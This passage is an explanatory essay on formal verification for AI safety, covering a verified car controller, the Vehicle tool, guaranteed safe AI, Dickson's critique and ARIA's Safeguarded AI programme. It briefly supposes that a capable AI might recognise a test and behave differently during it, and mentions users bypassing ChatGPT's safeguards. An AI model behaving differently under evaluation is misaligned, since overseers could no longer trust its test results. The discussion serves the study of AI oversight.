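1. Any controller that meets a certain condition in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that meets a matching condition on its numerical inputs and outputs also meets the condition in metres.
3. The trained network meets the numerical condition.

Let s be the current reading, p the previous one and c the controller's output. The condition in metres is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

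−1.25 < c + 2s − p < 1.25.

The limit of 1.25 follows from arithmetic. If the velocity and the wind stayed the same, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last, so its next position would be 2s − p. The controller's correction adds c to this. Sensor errors can make 2s − p wrong by up to 0.75 metres (twice 0.25, plus 0.25), and a shift in the wind can add another metre. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which keeps it on the road. If s is 2 and p is 1, for instance, the controller must return a value between −4.25 and −1.75.

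Daggitt and colleagues proved the first part in Agda, a proof assistant, by induction over the time steps. Proof assistants suit this kind of argument, but the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had only a few hundred neurons. Specialised solvers can handle far larger networks, so they suit the third part better.

The second part is where the embedding gap appears, because the network does not receive metres. Its inputs are rescaled so that −4 metres becomes 0 and 4 metres becomes 1. If x0 and x1 are the rescaled current and previous readings, and y0 is the output, the condition becomes

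2.75 < 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 < 5.25, with x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

A road engineer could check the version in metres but would struggle to spot a mistake in this one. With Vehicle, the engineer writes only the version in metres and the rescaling formula. Vehicle's compiler works out the numerical version and gives the solver Marabou two queries, one for each way the network could break the condition. If neither query has a solution, the network meets the condition, and Vehicle can export the result to Agda.

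Vehicle also turns the same specification into a penalty for training. In a simplified version, the penalty would be the amount by which c + 2s − p exceeds its limit. If the controller returns −1 for readings of 2 and 1, the total is 2 and the penalty is 0.75. Training reduces such penalties but doesn't prove that the network meets the specification, so the solver still has to check the finished network. Without a shared language, engineers have to write the specification separately for training, the solver and the proof assistant, and judge informally whether the three versions agree.

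The car is a demonstration that does not really need a network, since the formula c = p − 2s also meets the condition. It is also a favourable case for Vehicle because the rescaling is linear, so the compiler can eliminate the variables in metres with standard methods for linear equations and inequalities. A text classifier, by contrast, receives sentences as embeddings from a large language model, and nobody has a formula for which embeddings correspond to real sentences.

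### Properties that mention internal variables

Decompilation could allow further kinds of specification by giving names to quantities inside a network. An engineer could then require that some output cannot occur unless a certain internal condition is active. Suppose a banking assistant can call a function that transfers money, and an analyst has found an internal value u that seems to represent "the customer has confirmed the payment". The property would be

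for every x in D, if the model calls the transfer function, then u(x) > 0.

A solver can treat u as an extra output, as with the earlier guarantee about a forbidden feature. However, Cordeiro and colleagues list properties of hidden neurons among the properties that the older VNN-LIB format could not express.

The analyst chose the label for u, and it may be wrong. For example, u might respond to the word "yes" in the customer's last message, in which case "Yes, I know how transfers work, but please don't make one" would activate it. The proof would still be correct, but the assistant could send money the customer had asked it not to send. Nobody can check the label against every possible conversation with a bank, whereas Ameisen and colleagues could check the labels of their addition features exhaustively.

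To rule out this mistake, we must also prove that u is positive only when the customer has confirmed, which requires defining confirmation in terms of the text. Some variables can be defined this way. For example, a short program can determine whether a quotation mark is open, so a solver could compare the program's output with a unit named "open quotation mark" on every text in a bounded domain.

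In that case, however, the engineer could have stated the whole property in terms of the text and the output, although the internal variable might shorten the proof. Internal variables make it possible to state new properties mainly when nobody can define the condition in terms of the inputs, and then only tests can support the name given to the variable.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general way to deal with harm by modeling the AI system's surroundings as well as the system itself. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. In the car example, the equations for the wind and the car's position are the world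 model, staying on the road is the specification, and Agda and Marabou together are the verifier.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that converges as computation increases. The specification should reflect how much risk a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. Developers can use several specifications when no single one is adequate. The world model needs to include only effects relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should allow for more outcomes than can happen, so that its errors are on the safe side.

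Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A more capable AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day.

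They compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Tegmark would legally require artificial general intelligence (AGI) to meet quantitative safety limits, as medicines already must.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

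Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that models of bridges produce estimates, not guarantees. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world does not come with a complete set of symbolic rules. For example, if a gust shifts the wind by 1.5 instead of 1, the car could end up almost 3.5 metres from the centre and off the road. The proof would still be valid because it assumed that no such gust occurs.

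Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used the tool PropCheck to guarantee that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40 per cent of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

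The threats that most concern safety researchers are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements to start from, and a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

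With misinformation, the specification is a problem as well as the model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a true output can still be misinformation. The developer also cannot know in advance where a reader will repost an output.

Finally, a proof about a machine is useful only if it applies to the machine actually being used. A buyer would have to inspect the circuits for defects and hidden changes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot confirm that it runs the model the proof covers.

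A commenter on the essay objects that Dickson attacks a more ambitious claim than his opponents made. For example, one proposal was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating a human body. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof would show that the machine's control software rejects all of them. Such a proof is far more realistic, but it would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

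Omohundro also replied, accepting most of Dickson's specific points but drawing a different conclusion. He argued that engineers can design software, hardware and cryptography so that proofs are possible, instead of having to verify the systems they already have, and he expected AI systems to make those proofs easy to produce. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday phenomena. Others in the discussion answered that knowing the laws is not enough when nobody can calculate their consequences for something as complicated as a cell.

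Another participant pointed out that the problem arises even without physics. An engineer can prove that a program never overflows its memory. It is much harder to prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because that property concerns every system the program might reach, not just the program itself.

This distinction seems to settle much of the dispute. Omohundro's case is convincing for properties of a component that engineers design and can describe completely, while Dickson's is convincing for claims about everything that might follow from an AI system's actions, including most versions of "never causes harm". A limit on a component can still reduce the danger, as long as nobody presents it as proof of the broader claim.

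### What the Safeguarded AI programme has delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme to develop these ideas, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields such as energy networks and clinical trials, with a "gatekeeper" checking its actions. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

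In late 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for £18 million of machine-learning research. Dalrymple explains why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI companies were improving their models faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon be available anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been successful.

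His successor, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and hardware, and on cybersecurity as the first use of those tools. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

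The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA reports that a project on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising applications. The project is still building and testing its AI tools with industrial partners. ARIA also funds more than 20 theory projects, including work by two of Vehicle's creators on a logic for verified machine learning. Together, the theory projects are meant to produce a formal definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. None of this work has yet produced an AI system with a proved limit on the physical harm it can do, though the programme runs until the end of 2027.

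The move towards software fits Dickson's view of where formal verification works best, although ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason. Formal verification also has a better record in software. In an earlier programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

People will still have to decide what to prove when proofs become easier to produce. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is developing ways for people to write and audit both. She also treats as open Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in use.

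For errors in the world model, she proposes monitors that check whether observations still fit the model as the system runs. A monitor on the simulated car could check for movements that a wind shift of 1 cannot explain and hand control to a backup. This would help only if the monitor detected the gust while there was enough road left to correct the car's course.
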